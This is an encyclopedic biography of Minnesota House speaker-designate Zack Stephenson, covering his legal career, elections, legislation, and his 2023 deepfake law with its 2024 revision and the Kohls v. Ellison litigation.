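# Zack Stephenson: Minnesota attorney, legislator and author of the state's deepfake law

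## Who is Zack Stephenson, and how did he reach the Minnesota House?

Zack Stephenson is an attorney from Coon Rapids, a suburb north of Minneapolis. He has served in the Minnesota House of Representatives since 2019 and has led its Democratic-Farmer-Labor Party (DFL) members since September 2025. In November 2026 those members chose him as speaker-designate, their candidate to preside over the House. The full House will elect its speaker in January 2027.

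The DFL is Minnesota's affiliate of the national Democratic Party. The House is the larger chamber of the state legislature, with 134 members who each represent one district and serve two-year terms. After the November 2026 election, the DFL stood to hold 77 seats and the Republicans 57, with one very close race still facing a recount, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Session Daily* (2026). Serving in the House is a part-time job, and Ballotpedia's *Zack Stephenson* gives the base salary as $51,750 a year, so many members keep another occupation. The next session opens on January 12, 2027 and must end by May 17.

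Stephenson has held both of the key positions in Minnesota's lawmaking process, committee chair and chief author. He chaired the House Commerce Committee, and he was chief author of laws including the state's 2023 law on deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated recordings or images of a person. A bill's chief author introduces it, presents it to committees, deals with amendments and defends it on the floor. The bill goes first to a committee that covers its subject, whose chair decides whether it gets a hearing. Many bills die without one. If the committee approves the bill, it may have to pass through others, such as one that handles spending, before the whole House votes. It then needs 68 votes, a majority of all members and not only of those present. The Senate puts its own version through similar steps. If the two chambers pass different texts, a conference committee with members from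 both writes a single version, which each chamber must accept or reject without changes. The governor can then sign or veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

### Early campaigns

Stephenson graduated from Coon Rapids High School in 2002 and went to Knox College in Illinois, where he designed his own major in public policy. He recounts in Knox College's *Zachary Stephenson '06 Listed Among Minnesota Lawyer's Attorneys of the Year* that he and four other students received college credit for running a Minnesota legislative candidate's winning campaign in the autumn term of 2004. The candidate was Melissa Hortman, who later became speaker of the House. Stephenson succeeded her as DFL leader after an assassin killed her in June 2025. *About Zack*, on his website, calls him the campaign manager of Hortman's "first winning campaign". The two accounts are compatible,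 though the college's puts more emphasis on the team.

He graduated in 2006 and became a press assistant on Amy Klobuchar's first campaign for the U.S. Senate, which she won, according to the job history kept by Vote Smart, a voter-information group. In 2007 Stephenson worked for about seven months as a communications specialist for the DFL members of the state House, and that autumn he started at the University of Chicago Law School. He earned his law degree in 2010 and that year was also deputy campaign manager for John Choi, a candidate for county attorney in Ramsey County, which contains St. Paul. Klobuchar is now governor-elect, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Session Daily* (2026) of November 19, and from January 2027 she will sign or veto the bills that Stephenson's House passes.

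### Law firm and county attorney's office

Stephenson spent the summer of 2009 at Faegre & Benson, a large Minneapolis law firm, and joined it as an associate in 2011. The firm soon became Faegre Baker Daniels, and he stayed until 2016. His paid work was corporate litigation, much of it for agricultural businesses or on environmental matters. In one of his bigger cases, he helped defend a Fortune 500 company against claims for damage to natural resources. He also represented clients pro bono, including domestic violence victims seeking orders of protection.

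In 2016 he moved to the Hennepin County Attorney's Office, which covers Minneapolis, as an assistant county attorney handling criminal cases. Accounts differ on whether he still works there. Share (2024), in *Zack Stephenson, Minnesota House 35A*, an October profile for the *Minneapolis Labor Review*, described him as prosecuting cases whenever the legislature was out of session. The Minnesota Legislative Reference Library's *Zack Stephenson* lists his occupation for the 2025–2026 term as "Prosecutor". His official member page, the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Rep. Zack Stephenson*, used the same word in June 2026, as did *Zack Stephenson* from the DLCC, the national Democratic committee for state legislative races, during the 2026 campaign. He probably still held the post in 2026, although such entries can be out of date and leading a caucus leaves much less time for a second job.

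### The Anoka-Hennepin case

One pro bono case, involving the schools he had attended, takes up more of Stephenson's campaign biography than the rest of his legal career. The Anoka-Hennepin School District, the largest in Minnesota, had nearly 40,000 students in 37 schools. Five current and former students alleged in the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Complaint* (2011), which opened the lawsuit, that classmates had harassed them for years because they were gay or bisexual, or were thought to be. They described anti-gay slurs nearly every school day, and said students had choked them, shoved them into lockers, urinated on them and, in one instance, stabbed one of them in the neck with a pencil. When they reported the harassment, they said, school officials told one of them to "lay low" and another to try to stay out of people's way.

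The students blamed district policy as well as individual staff. Since 2009 a written rule had required employees to "remain neutral on matters regarding sexual orientation", even in student-led discussions. The students' lawyers argued that the rule made teachers hold back from confronting anti-gay bullying when they might have acted firmly against other kinds, and kept staff from answering anti-gay stereotypes with basic facts. The complaint also referred to at least four lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender students in the district who had died by suicide between November 2009 and July 2010.

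The U.S. Department of Justice was already investigating the district, having received a complaint about it in November 2010. Together with the Department of Education, it interviewed more than 60 people and reviewed over 7,000 pages of district documents. The Justice Department's *Complaint-in-Intervention* (2012), the filing with which the government joined the suit, includes some of what investigators heard. One boy's school had told him to make a hand signal to a hallway camera whenever someone harassed him, and to leave each class a few minutes early. He lost teaching time and often got his homework assignments late, and the harassment continued in classrooms, restrooms and the lunchroom.

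The students and the government brought slightly different claims. The students based their claims about sexual orientation on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection and the Minnesota Human Rights Act, and their claims about sex on Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education. All the parties acknowledged in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motion* (2012) that the federal statutes the department enforced did not expressly cover harassment based solely on sexual orientation. The department therefore based its claims on sexual harassment and on the harassment of students who did not fit gender stereotypes, such as a boy who played a sport his classmates thought was for girls.

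Before suing, the students' lawyers sent the district a demand letter on May 24, 2011, asking it to change its policies. The district declined, according to *Doe v. Anoka-Hennepin School District No. 11*, a summary by the National Center for Lesbian Rights (NCLR), which was co-counsel. The five students sued on July 21, and a sixth filed a separate suit on August 9. The defendants were the district, its school board and several administrators. The case never came near a trial. A magistrate judge held twelve days of mediation over seven months, and the first eleven ended without a settlement, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doe v. Anoka-Hennepin School District*. The students or their parents signed a settlement on the twelfth day, March 1, 2012.

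Stephenson worked on the case, but it is hard to tell how much he contributed. The signature pages of the U.S. Department of Justice's *Consent Decree* (2012) list him as the last of four Faegre lawyers for the first five students, alongside three from the Southern Poverty Law Center and one from the National Center for Lesbian Rights. This supports the statement on his website that he represented five students. The website also says he worked with the Justice Department, the Southern Poverty Law Center and the school board "to negotiate a landmark settlement". He may well have done so, but he was a new associate on a team of eight, and the motions filed for the students alone carried the names of two colleagues, Michael Ponto and Christopher Dolan. Stephenson told Knox College that many of the problems had been evident when he was a pupil in the district, and that when he arrived at Faegre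 and heard some of its lawyers were looking into the schools, "I just had to be involved."

A consent decree is a settlement that a judge turns into a court order, so a party who breaks it can be taken back to court. This one ran for five years. The parties expected to need about a year to design the changes, followed by four more years, long enough for one class to go through high school. The district had to hire an outside consultant and rewrite its harassment policies with the consultant's advice and the federal government's approval. Staff had to investigate every incident, whoever reported it, and log it electronically. A Title IX coordinator would check how each school had handled sex-based harassment, and an equity coordinator would do the same for harassment over sexual orientation.

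The decree also required yearly harassment training for all students and all staff who dealt with them, and someone qualified to help with mental health concerns had to be available throughout the school day. Every trimester, the district had to identify the "hot-spots" where harassment happened most, including on school buses, decide how to address them, for example by posting staff or adding cameras, and report to the government on its compliance. The district's insurer paid the six students $270,000 in total. The district denied breaking any law, and the students agreed not to present the decree as an admission that it had.

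This settlement led to the award that Stephenson mentions in his biography, a place on the "Attorneys of the Year" list for 2012 in *Minnesota Lawyer*, a legal newspaper. His old firm, Faegre Drinker, reports in *Protections to Prevent LGBTQ Harassment Implemented by School District After Settlement* (2012) that the newspaper named the whole pro bono team, and Knox College says the list included lawyers from both sides of the case. Stephenson said he felt "complete shock" at being on it so early in his career.

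It is less certain whether the decree worked. Stephenson writes on his website that bullying and harassment in the district have since decreased, but he gives no figures. The decree expired at the end of its full term in March 2017, with no further litigation in that case. The Star Tribune's *Parent of transgender teen files suit alleging bias at Coon Rapids High* covered a later suit, which alleged that the school board barred a transgender student from the boys' locker room in February 2016, while the district was still under federal monitoring. A single lawsuit about a board decision, rather than bullying by other students, cannot show that harassment failed to fall, but it does suggest that the district's problems continued after the settlement.

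### Elections

Stephenson's first public post was on the Coon Rapids Planning Commission, the kind of city body that reviews zoning and development proposals. He joined in 2012, became vice-chair in 2017 and left in 2018, the year he ran for the House.

The seat he sought, District 36A, had belonged to a Republican, Mark Uglem, who was not on the ballot that November. Stephenson beat the Republican nominee, Bill Maresh, by 881 votes, and two years later he beat Maresh again by less. Ballotpedia gives these totals for his first four races:

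| Year | District | Republican opponent | Stephenson | Opponent | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 36A | Bill Maresh | 9,759 (52.3%) | 8,878 (47.6%) | 881 |
| 2020 | 36A | Bill Maresh | 12,419 (51.3%) | 11,744 (48.5%) | 675 |
| 2022 | 35A | John Heinrich | 9,043 (52.4%) | 8,187 (47.5%) | 856 |
| 2024 | 35A | Josh Jungling | 11,822 (51.8%) | 10,950 (48.0%) | 872 |

The 2022 race looked like the most dangerous of these four. Minnesota redraws its districts after each census, and the new map put Stephenson in the same district as John Heinrich, the Republican incumbent from the old District 35A. Stephenson's old district had reached into Hennepin County, while the new one, which takes in Anoka and part of Coon Rapids, lies wholly within Anoka County. He won by about five percentage points, the widest of the four margins as a share of the vote. The narrowest had come in 2020, against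 an opponent he had already beaten once.

He has never won one of these contests by as many as 900 votes, so either party could plausibly take his district. He had no DFL primary opponent in any of the four. He won a fifth term on November 3, 2026, and two days later his colleagues made him speaker-designate.

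## What has he done as a legislator, and how did he become speaker-designate?

Most of Stephenson's laws deal with consumers, energy or business, the subjects of most of his committee work. In his first term, 2019–2020, he sat on the Commerce Committee and on the Ways and Means Committee's divisions for energy and climate and for jobs and economic development, according to the Minnesota Legislative Reference Library. He became chair of Commerce, which handles consumer protection, finance and much of the state's technology regulation, in 2021 and led it until the DFL lost its House majority in the 2024 election. In his last two years as chair, he also served on the committees for climate and energy and for elections.

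That election left the House tied, 67 to 67. A court then ruled that one winning DFL candidate did not live in the district, which gave Republicans a temporary lead. They chaired the committees until a special election restored the tie. From then on, each committee had one chair from each party, except the one overseeing fraud prevention and state agencies, which a Republican chaired alone. Stephenson was a non-voting member of Ways and Means, which reviews spending bills before they reach the floor, until he became its co-chair on March 17, 2025. He also sat on Commerce and Taxes that year.

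### Laws passed with a Republican Senate

Republicans controlled the state Senate throughout Stephenson's first four years, so his bills needed their support to become law. His first notable success, in 2019, was the repeal of what was known as the marital rape exception, which had barred some sexual assault charges when the accused and the victim were married or living together as a couple. Prosecutors could already charge a spouse who used force, so the exception mainly affected victims who could not consent, for example because they were drugged or asleep. A woman whose husband had drugged and assaulted her campaigned for the repeal. The House passed it 130 to 0, the Senate approved it at the end of April and Governor Tim Walz signed it in early May.

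In the same session, Stephenson secured a provision in the transportation budget for the first steps toward a new Mississippi River bridge between Ramsey and Dayton, near his district.

His next significant law was a COVID-19 relief bill. As its chief author in June 2020, he set aside $62.5 million for small businesses that could not operate normally, including $18 million reserved for those with fewer than six employees. Each business could receive up to $10,000. The help was modest, since the money could fund only 6,250 grants of the full amount. The House passed the bill 129 to 5, and the Senate passed it unanimously.

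His two energy laws of 2021 were more technical and have probably had more lasting effects. Minnesota had long required its utilities to run programs that help customers save energy, such as rebates for better insulation or appliances. The Energy Conservation and Optimization Act raised the yearly savings target for the large investor-owned electric utilities from 1.5% to 1.75% of their sales and made utilities spend more on low-income households. It also allowed "fuel switching", in which a utility pays customers to replace fuel-burning equipment with efficient electric equipment. The older rules had discouraged this. A household that replaces a propane furnace with an electric heat pump uses less energy overall but more electricity, so the switch would have counted against a program that measured only electricity savings.

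The Natural Gas Innovation Act lets utilities that sell natural gas, which heats most Minnesota homes, propose plans to state regulators for cutting emissions. If regulators approve a plan, the utility can recover the cost from customers, within limits. A plan can include gas captured from farm waste or landfills, hydrogen made with clean electricity, carbon capture, or helping customers use less gas. The act also set a goal of using less fossil gas and required regulators to open a proceeding on the future of the gas system. Utilities and some clean-energy groups could both support this approach. Its weakness is that spending on alternative gases may prolong the life of a pipeline network that the state might do better to shrink.

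Another 2021 law protects people repaying student loans. Most borrowers deal with a servicer, a company they cannot choose that collects payments and handles requests to change a repayment plan. The law requires servicers to get a state license and forbids them to mislead borrowers or misapply payments. The student loan rules and the gas act both passed inside a large commerce and energy budget bill. Such bundling is common in Minnesota, and it helps a committee chair in a divided legislature because each party can accept some things it dislikes in exchange for things it wants.

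In 2022 the House passed Stephenson's bill to legalize sports betting, which would have given the state's Native American tribes control of the market. The Senate did not agree to it, partly because some senators wanted a share for the horse-racing tracks. Attempts in 2023 and 2024 also failed.

### Cannabis legalization

The DFL won the Senate by one seat in November 2022 and kept the House and the governor's office. Legalizing cannabis was one of the first things the party took up. The House had already passed a legalization bill in 2021, written by Ryan Winkler, then the majority leader, but the Republican Senate never voted on it. Winkler had since left the legislature, and Stephenson became chief author of the new version, House File 100. Senator Lindsey Port was chief author in the Senate.

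Because the bill created an industry, it touched on many areas, including crime, farming, taxes, local government, health and employment. Stephenson took it through more than a dozen House committees between January and April 2023, and each could examine and amend the part it knew about. The process was slow and gave opponents many chances to speak, but it also meant that a large share of the House had worked on the text before the floor vote. The DFL had 70 members and the bill needed 68 votes, so he could lose only two DFL votes without Republican support.

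The House first passed the bill on April 25, by 71 to 59, and the Senate passed its own version three days later, by 34 to 33. A conference committee reconciled the two. The House version let a person keep 1.5 pounds of cannabis at home and the Senate version 5, and the committee settled on 2. It also chose the Senate's 10% tax on sales over the House's 8%. The House passed the final text on May 18 by 73 to 57, so at least three Republicans voted for it. The Senate followed within days, by 34 to 32, and Walz signed the bill on May 30.

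Since August 1, 2023, adults aged 21 and over have been able to carry up to two ounces of cannabis in public and grow up to eight plants at home, no more than four of them flowering. The law set up a state agency, the Office of Cannabis Management, to license growers and shops. It also ordered the state to clear misdemeanor cannabis convictions automatically and created a board to review more serious ones case by case. Cities and counties cannot ban cannabis shops, but they can limit them to one for every 12,500 residents.

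Opponents included most Republican legislators, police organizations and the state's trucking association. They warned of more impaired driving and pointed out that police had no roadside test for cannabis as reliable as a breath test for alcohol. They also expected teenage use to rise and objected that towns would have to accept shops they did not want. Supporters answered that people were already buying cannabis illegally, with no product testing or age checks, and that Black Minnesotans were far more likely than white Minnesotans to be arrested for it.

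Building the legal market took much longer than passing the law. Some tribal nations, which regulate sales on their own land, opened shops in 2023, but state-licensed shops did not start selling cannabis to the general adult public until September 2025. For two years, adults could legally possess cannabis, but most had no legal place nearby to buy it.

### Consumer and election laws, and two defeats in court

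Stephenson wrote several other measures during the two years of full DFL control, including the deepfake law and a rebate for buyers of electric vehicles. The bills he took before committees included one that required health plans to cover abortion and another that banned price gouging during an "abnormal market disruption", such as a natural disaster. The president of the Minnesota Retailers Association testified for the price gouging ban, which became law in 2023. A third bill prohibited betting on "historical" horse races, in which customers wager on races that have already taken place, usually at machines that look and play much like slot machines. The abortion coverage and horse racing measures became law in 2024.

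Two more of his proposals became law in 2023 but later met setbacks in federal court. The first limited price increases on generic and other off-patent drugs. It barred manufacturers from raising a drug's price, adjusted for inflation, by more than 15% in a year or 40% over three years if the increase also exceeded $30 for a month's supply. It also barred them from withdrawing a drug from Minnesota to avoid the limit.

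A trade group for generic drug makers challenged the law in *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison*. Manufacturers mostly sell to wholesalers in other states, which then supply Minnesota's pharmacies. The group argued that Minnesota was therefore controlling the price of sales made entirely elsewhere, which the U.S. Constitution forbids. Minnesota replied that the limit applied only to drugs that ended up in the state. That reasonably describes the law's purpose, but the courts looked at where the regulated sale happened. In December 2023 a federal judge found that the group's argument would probably succeed and issued a preliminary injunction, an order that stops enforcement while a lawsuit continues. A federal appeals court upheld the order in 2025.

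The second law barred "foreign-influenced" corporations from spending money on Minnesota elections. Federal law already forbids such spending by foreign citizens and companies, but allows it by American corporations with foreign shareholders. The Minnesota law covered any corporation in which one foreign investor held at least 1%, or several together held at least 5%. Those thresholds are so low that the law would have covered many of the large companies listed on American stock exchanges.

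The Minnesota Chamber of Commerce challenged the ban as a violation of free speech. County attorneys enforce the state's campaign laws, so the first defendant named was John Choi, the Ramsey County attorney whose campaign Stephenson had helped run in 2010. A federal judge blocked the ban in December 2023, days before it was due to take effect, and ruled against it permanently in January 2025. The main problem was the lack of evidence that a foreign investor with 1% of a company's shares could steer its political spending. A higher threshold would have been easier to defend but would have covered far fewer companies.

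### From caucus leader to speaker-designate

Melissa Hortman had led the House DFL since before Stephenson joined the House, and he had known her since working on her 2004 campaign. After her assassination in June 2025, the caucus had no permanent leader that summer. It chose Stephenson on September 8, according to the Minnesota Legislative Reference Library, though some accounts give September 9, when news outlets reported the result. He gave up all his committee seats the same day.

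Hortman's death had left the DFL one seat behind the Republicans, and a special election later that September restored the tie. Republican Lisa Demuth remained speaker. With 67 members, one short of a majority, the DFL under Stephenson could block Republican bills but could not pass its own without at least one Republican vote.

The election of November 3, 2026 removed that constraint. The DFL won 77 seats to the Republicans' 57, its largest majority since 2009–2010, when it held 87. Two days later the caucus named Stephenson speaker-designate and chose two Minneapolis members, Jamie Long as majority leader and Samantha Sencer-Mura as majority whip. "We'll govern in a way that would make her proud," Stephenson said of Hortman in a statement published by the Minnesota House of Representatives.

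One House seat remained in doubt for a few weeks. *Rep. Brad Finstad requests recount after loss to Jake Johnson* (MPR News, 2026) reported that Nolan West, a Republican from Blaine, had beaten the DFL's Amanda Matchett by 22 votes and that Anoka County would recount the ballots on November 23. West kept the seat, according to *Minnesota recounts* (Hoggard, 2026), so the DFL's majority did not change.

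If all the DFL members vote for him when the session opens on January 12, 2027, Stephenson will become the 60th speaker. Besides presiding over debates, the speaker appoints committee chairs and decides which committee receives a bill, and so has a large say in which bills get a hearing.

### Plans for 2027

Stephenson's most specific promise so far is about guns. He says bills to ban semi-automatic weapons and high-capacity magazines will come at the very start of the session, according to CBS News' *Incoming Minnesota House Speaker Zack Stephenson vows to revive semi-automatic weapons ban*. Demand for a ban grew after August 2025, when a gunman fired into a Minneapolis church during a school Mass and killed two children. Republicans resisted a ban then and called instead for spending on school security and mental health care.

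He has also reorganized the House's committees. There will be 33 committees and divisions, up from 25, including a new one for AI and social media and a continuing one on fraud, a central theme of the Republican campaign. Sencer-Mura named the economy, children, health care, the environment and "the ills of big tech" as the caucus's concerns, in MPR News' *Minnesota Republicans hope for a seat at the table* (2026).

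Money may limit these plans more than votes do. The legislature must write a two-year budget in 2027, and Governor-elect Amy Klobuchar has said she will not raise taxes. Hoggard (2026) pointed out in *Minnesota Capitol* that her pledge could complicate some of the DFL's biggest plans. Harry Niska, the new Republican leader in the House, told MPR News that the House and Senate DFL had campaigned on "about $14 billion of new spending" while the state already had a structural deficit, meaning that its regular spending exceeds its regular income. He said his members would act as a check on the DFL and hold it accountable if it raised costs or let fraud continue. He was friendlier about Klobuchar, who had called him, and said Republicans agreed with much of what she had talked about in her campaign.

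Republicans cannot block ordinary bills in the House. Stephenson can lose nine of his 77 members and still have the 68 votes he needs, whereas in 2023 the DFL could lose only two. This lets members from closely divided districts vote against a bill that is unpopular at home, which could matter for a weapons ban. Stephenson represents such a district, though as speaker he can hardly avoid his party's most difficult votes. Republicans keep some leverage over construction projects because the state constitution requires three-fifths of each chamber to approve borrowing for them. That is 81 votes in the House, so he will need at least four Republicans.

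## How did he come to write Minnesota's deepfake law, and has it survived in court?

In February 2023 Stephenson, then chair of the Commerce Committee, presented the deepfake bill, House File 1370, to the House elections committee. He explained what deepfakes are and how they could damage people and elections, then told members that ChatGPT had written everything he had said so far from a one-sentence prompt. The committee's chair, Mike Freiberg, thanked him for "that unsettling testimony", according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota legislators want to crack down on 'deep fake' disinformation* (2023).

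Because of the demonstration, Stephenson's opening remarks are poor evidence of what he thinks. The Minnesota Legislature's official report of the hearing, *Can deep fakes be regulated?*, quotes him on "synthetic media" and on propaganda that could sway voters, but doesn't mention ChatGPT. He gave the speech again on the House floor on March 30 and added that his legislative assistant had written the prompt. Saadeh's *MN House Passes HF1370* quotes nearly identical sentences from that day and attributes them to ChatGPT, so ChatGPT probably wrote the lines in the official report too.

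The first version of Stephenson's bill banned election deepfakes for 60 days before a vote. At the hearing, Paul Torkelson, a Republican, asked whether that was long enough, since parties often start attacking a candidate as soon as the other side endorses them. Stephenson said he had taken the figure from California and that it was not a magic number, but that limits on speech had to be "narrowly tailored". The phrase comes from constitutional law. When a government restricts speech because of its content, courts usually require it to have a compelling reason and to restrict no more speech than necessary. Stephenson's reason was that just before an election nobody has time to discover a fake and expose it. By the same logic, the law need not ban a fake released much earlier, because there would be time to rebut it.

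The bill's provisions on sexual deepfakes addressed a more immediate problem than its election provisions. Minnesota already made it a crime to share private sexual images without consent, but Stephenson said, after consulting the House's nonpartisan research staff, that the statute probably did not cover fabricated ones. People had already spread realistic sexual deepfakes of Minnesotans. The election provisions were mostly a precaution, because election deepfakes had not yet become a major problem. Stephenson modeled the bill on laws in California and Texas and combined them with parts of Minnesota's existing law.

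### How the bill passed

By the time the House voted on March 30, the election period had grown from 60 to 90 days. Anne Neu Brindley, a Republican who supported the bill, tried to amend its treatment of edited photographs. The bill covered fake "speech or conduct", and she thought it could be hard to tell what speech or conduct a still picture showed. Stephenson answered that the standard was clear enough, since the test was whether the item appeared to show someone authentically saying or doing something they had not said or done. He also worried that a fake photograph could do harm with no chance of redress.

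Torkelson, who had been searching the rules for a ban on speeches by ChatGPT, congratulated Stephenson on "his best speech of the year". Harry Niska, now the Republican leader, called the bill good but "not quite there". He wanted clear lines so that people would know what they could legally publish and nobody could use a prosecution or lawsuit as a campaign weapon. The amendment failed, and the House passed the bill 127 to 0.

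The agreement broke down briefly in May. The Senate passed an amended version 64 to 1, the House refused it, and a conference committee that included Stephenson wrote a compromise. On May 12, according to the roll calls in LegiScan's *MN HF1370* (2023), the House voted 70 to 58 against sending the compromise back for more work, then passed it by only 71 to 57. Walter Hudson, a Republican who had praised the bill on the floor, took his name off it the next day. On May 15 the House reversed itself and returned the bill to the conference committee. The second compromise passed the House 131 to 0 on May 16 and the Senate 66 to 1 on May 17. Governor Tim Walz signed it on May 26.

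### What the law covers

The session law, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 58--H.F.No. 1370*, took effect on August 1, 2023. It lets victims of sexual deepfakes sue, makes spreading such deepfakes a crime, and creates a separate crime for election deepfakes. Its definitions of a deepfake are almost the same throughout. The recording or image must be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it shows a real individual's speech or conduct, and its production must have depended substantially on technical means rather than on a human impersonator. The definition does not mention AI, so a skilled photo edit could qualify.

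To win a civil case over a sexual deepfake, a victim has to prove several things:

- The defendant spread the deepfake knowing that the victim had not consented to its public release.
- It realistically shows the victim in a sexual act, or shows intimate parts as the victim's. These can be another person's or wholly artificial.
- Someone could identify the victim, either from the deepfake itself or from details displayed with it, such as a name or a social media account.

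The victim's consent to making the deepfake, or to sharing it privately, is no defense. The victim can recover financial losses, damages for mental anguish, any profit the defendant made, legal fees and a penalty of up to $100,000. The court can also order the defendant to stop and fine the defendant up to $1,000 for each day they disobey. The time limit for suing starts only when the victim discovers that the deepfake has spread.

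A person commits the matching crime by intentionally sharing a deepfake when they knew, or reasonably should have known, that the victim did not consent. It is normally a gross misdemeanor, but the maximum sentence rises to three years in prison if, for example, the offender wanted to profit, meant to harass the victim or posted the deepfake on a website. Because so many of these images spread online, the heavier penalty could easily apply more often than the lighter one.

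The election crime is in section 609.771 of Minnesota Statutes. Under the 2023 wording, prosecutors had to prove that a person:

- spread a deepfake, or agreed to do so;
- knew, or reasonably should have known, that it was a deepfake;
- did this within 90 days before an election;
- lacked the consent of the individual it depicted; and
- intended to injure a candidate or influence the result.

A first offense carries up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine. The maximum rises to about a year and $3,000 if the offender intended to cause violence or bodily harm, and to five years and $10,000 for a repeat offense within five years. The attorney general, county and city attorneys, the person shown and any candidate the deepfake is likely to injure can also ask a court to stop its spread.

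The election provision protects speakers less than the two sexual-deepfake provisions do. Both of those have exceptions for scientific research, education and matters of public interest, while the election crime had none in 2023. The election provision also offers less protection to internet companies. The Minnesota House's official summary of the bill, *House passes plan to deep-six some deep fake activity*, described immunity for internet services without limiting it to one kind of deepfake, but in the enacted text that immunity appears only in the crime for sexual deepfakes. The civil provision preserves the protection that platforms already have under federal law, and the election provision does not mention platforms.

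### The 2024 revision

In January 2024, just before New Hampshire's presidential primary, a robocall imitating Joe Biden's voice told voters to save their votes for November. Stephenson cited it the next month when he brought House File 3625 to the elections committee. The Minnesota Legislature's *Lawmaker says 'aggressive' action needed to combat use of AI, deepfakes* (2024) quotes him as saying, "Deepfakes are here, people are doing them." Secretary of State Steve Simon testified for the bill, though he knew of no such call in Minnesota.

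The bill would have stripped convicted candidates of their nomination or office and extended the ban to the period before party nominating conventions. It would also have widened the definition of a deepfake to include altered material that gave a reasonable person a "fundamentally and materially different understanding" of what someone had said or done. The law could then have covered misleading edits of genuine recordings, where it is much harder to say what is fake.

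Torkelson tried to delete the new penalties. He said that taking people off the ballot was "weaponizing" the law beyond what members had intended when they voted for it in 2023. Stephenson answered that a candidate who knowingly breaks the law to win office needs to be treated harshly. The amendment failed, and the committee approved the bill on a split voice vote. Erin Maye Quade, the 2023 law's chief author in the Senate, had a bill there with the same forfeiture penalty. Stangl (2024) summarized that bill for senators in *S.F. No. 3550*.

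The changes that became law went through a larger elections bill, House File 4772, and took effect on July 1, 2024. The wider definition was not among them. The amended statute, the Minnesota Legislature's *609.771 Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*, differs from the 2023 version in these main ways:

| | 2023 law | Since July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knew, or reasonably should have known, that it was a deepfake | Knew, or acted with reckless disregard about whether it was |
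| Period | 90 days before an election | 90 days before a party nominating convention, or after absentee voting starts for a primary or general election |
| Convicted state or local candidates | No extra penalty | Lose the nomination or office and cannot take an appointment to it |
| Broadcasters | No exception | Exempt when federal law requires them to carry a candidate's deepfake |

Some of this narrowed the law. Under the old knowledge test, a person could be guilty of sharing a fake through carelessness. Recklessness is harder to prove because it generally means knowing there is a serious risk that the item is fake and sharing it anyway.

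The new period adds the weeks before conventions, when the early attacks that worried Torkelson often begin. Judges and reporters have described it as an addition to the old one, but it also removes the general 90-day clause. Before a general election, the ban now begins when absentee voting does, usually 46 days before the election, which is about six weeks later than it began in 2023.

### The free-speech objection

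Two federal lawsuits have challenged the election crime, but not the sexual-deepfake provisions. By September 2026, neither lawsuit had led to a ruling on whether the election crime is constitutional.

The challengers mainly object that the First Amendment protects much false political speech, and that the usual remedy is for other people to answer it. Minnesota instead threatens speakers with jail. The statute has no written exception for parody, and it depends on what a "reasonable person" would believe, which a speaker has to guess in advance. The challengers also say that removing a convicted candidate from office would override the voters.

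The state replies that the law does not cover parody or satire, because it applies only to fakes that people would reasonably take for real. States United, a group that has represented Minnesota without charge, takes the same view in its summary, *Kohls v. Ellison*. The state's experts also said that answering a deepfake with more speech is not enough. Stephenson made a similar point in 2023 about the lack of time for a rebuttal, which is convincing for a fake released the weekend before an election but much less so for one released almost three months before a party convention.

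Two outside law professors have seen some merit on both sides. Alan Rozenshtein thought the law generally acceptable but said it raised a First Amendment issue, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk's X lawsuit alleges Minnesota's 'deepfake' ban censors free speech*. He counted it in the law's favor that it applies only in the 90 days before an election. David Schultz said in FOX 9's *Musk vs. Minnesota* (2025) that courts dislike giving government much discretion to judge what people say, but have only recently had to consider deepfakes.

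Similar laws have done worse elsewhere. A federal judge in California blocked the state's ban on "materially deceptive" videos of candidates on First Amendment grounds, and later barred the state from enforcing a related law against X because it conflicted with federal protection for platforms. Manney (2026) reported in *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies* that a judge also halted Montana's law over concerns about viewpoint discrimination. That objection may fit Minnesota's law less well because people can make flattering fakes, as well as hostile ones, with intent to "influence the result."

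### *Kohls v. Ellison*

Christopher Kohls makes political videos under the name "Mr Reagan". On July 26, 2024, he posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice said, "I was selected because I am the ultimate diversity hire." The YouTube title included the word "PARODY", and a notice said sounds or visuals were digitally generated or heavily edited. Elon Musk shared the video on X, his social media platform, without saying it was a parody. Mary Franson, a Republican member of the Minnesota House, then shared Musk's post, also without a label.

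In September 2024, Kohls and Franson sued Keith Ellison, the state's attorney general, and Chad Larson, the county attorney where Franson lives. In October they asked for a preliminary injunction. Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused it in January 2025 in the *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

Provinzino first had to decide whether either plaintiff had standing. Nobody had prosecuted them, and Larson said he was not investigating anyone under the law. People can challenge a law before the state enforces it against them, but they must show that they intend to do something it arguably forbids and that they face a credible threat of prosecution. Provinzino ruled that Kohls had not shown this. She reasoned that no reasonable viewer would mistake a video labeled as parody for the real Harris, so his videos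 were not deepfakes under the statute.

Franson, by contrast, had standing because of the unlabeled Harris video. The judge was "quite confident" that nobody would believe one picture she had shared, which showed Walz waving so hard that his forearms flew off. The video was a closer call. The state insisted that it was implausible even without a label, but one of the state's own experts had written that viewers often cannot tell whether deepfakes are real. Some prominent people, including Senator Amy Klobuchar, had also treated Musk's post as realistic.

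Franson still lost because she had waited more than 16 months after the law's enactment to seek an injunction of this kind, which is meant for urgent harm. She had also voted for the law. Provinzino found it hard to accept that she had not understood its scope, and called the harm partly self-inflicted. Franson's lawyer argued that there had been no elections in 2023 for the law to affect, but Minnesota had held state and local elections that year. Kohls, by contrast, had sued over California's law the day its governor signed it.

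The judge also excluded a declaration by one of the state's experts, Jeff Hancock, which contained citations that ChatGPT had invented.

A federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, upheld the decision on February 9, 2026. Kohls had added an argument that the law would cost him income by discouraging other people from sharing his work. Colloton (2026), in *Kohls v. Ellison*, noted that people had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times and that Kohls had no evidence that the law had discouraged anyone. The plaintiffs' lawyer said they wanted guidance on the constitutional question, but the judges declined to give it because they could decide the appeal without answering that question.

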